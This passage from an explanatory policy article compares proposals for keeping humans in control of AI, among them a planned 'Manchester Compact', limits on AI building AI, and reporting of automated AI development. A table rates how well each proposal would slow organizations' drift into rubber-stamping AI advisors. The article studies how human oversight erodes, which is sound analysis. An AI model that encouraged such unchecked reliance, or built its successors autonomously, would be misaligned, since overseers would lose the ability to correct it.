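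Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement between governments on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is only a plan so far, and "human oversight" could mean little more than a person signing off on an AI's decisions.

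Constantin reports that Amodei would consider narrower limits: restricting how autonomously AI may build the next generation of AI, and slowing or stopping some deployments to give people time to adapt to job losses. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that Mowshowitz cites, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated.

These proposals mainly address superintelligence, which the hospital's advisor isn't. Some would still slow an unplanned drift:

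| Proposal | Likely effect on drift in ordinary organizations |
|---|---|
| Limits on how far AI may exceed people | Small. Advisors below the limit are already good enough for people to stop reading. |
| Limits on AI building AI | Small and indirect, through slower improvement. |
| Slower deployment where jobs are at risk | Moderate, because more people would keep doing the work and could take it back. |
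| Reports on automated AI development | Small at first, but other organizations could copy them. |
| Manchester Compact | Moderate if the independent checks test whether overseers change anything, otherwise small. |
| Delay until 2040 | Mixed. People gain time to build protections but spend more years relying on advisors. |

The AI 2040 plan delays superintelligence to give the world time to prepare for it. The delay could undermine that preparation if officials spend it approving the recommendations of ordinary AI advisors, because fewer officials may then be able to judge a proposal to hand authority to superintelligence.
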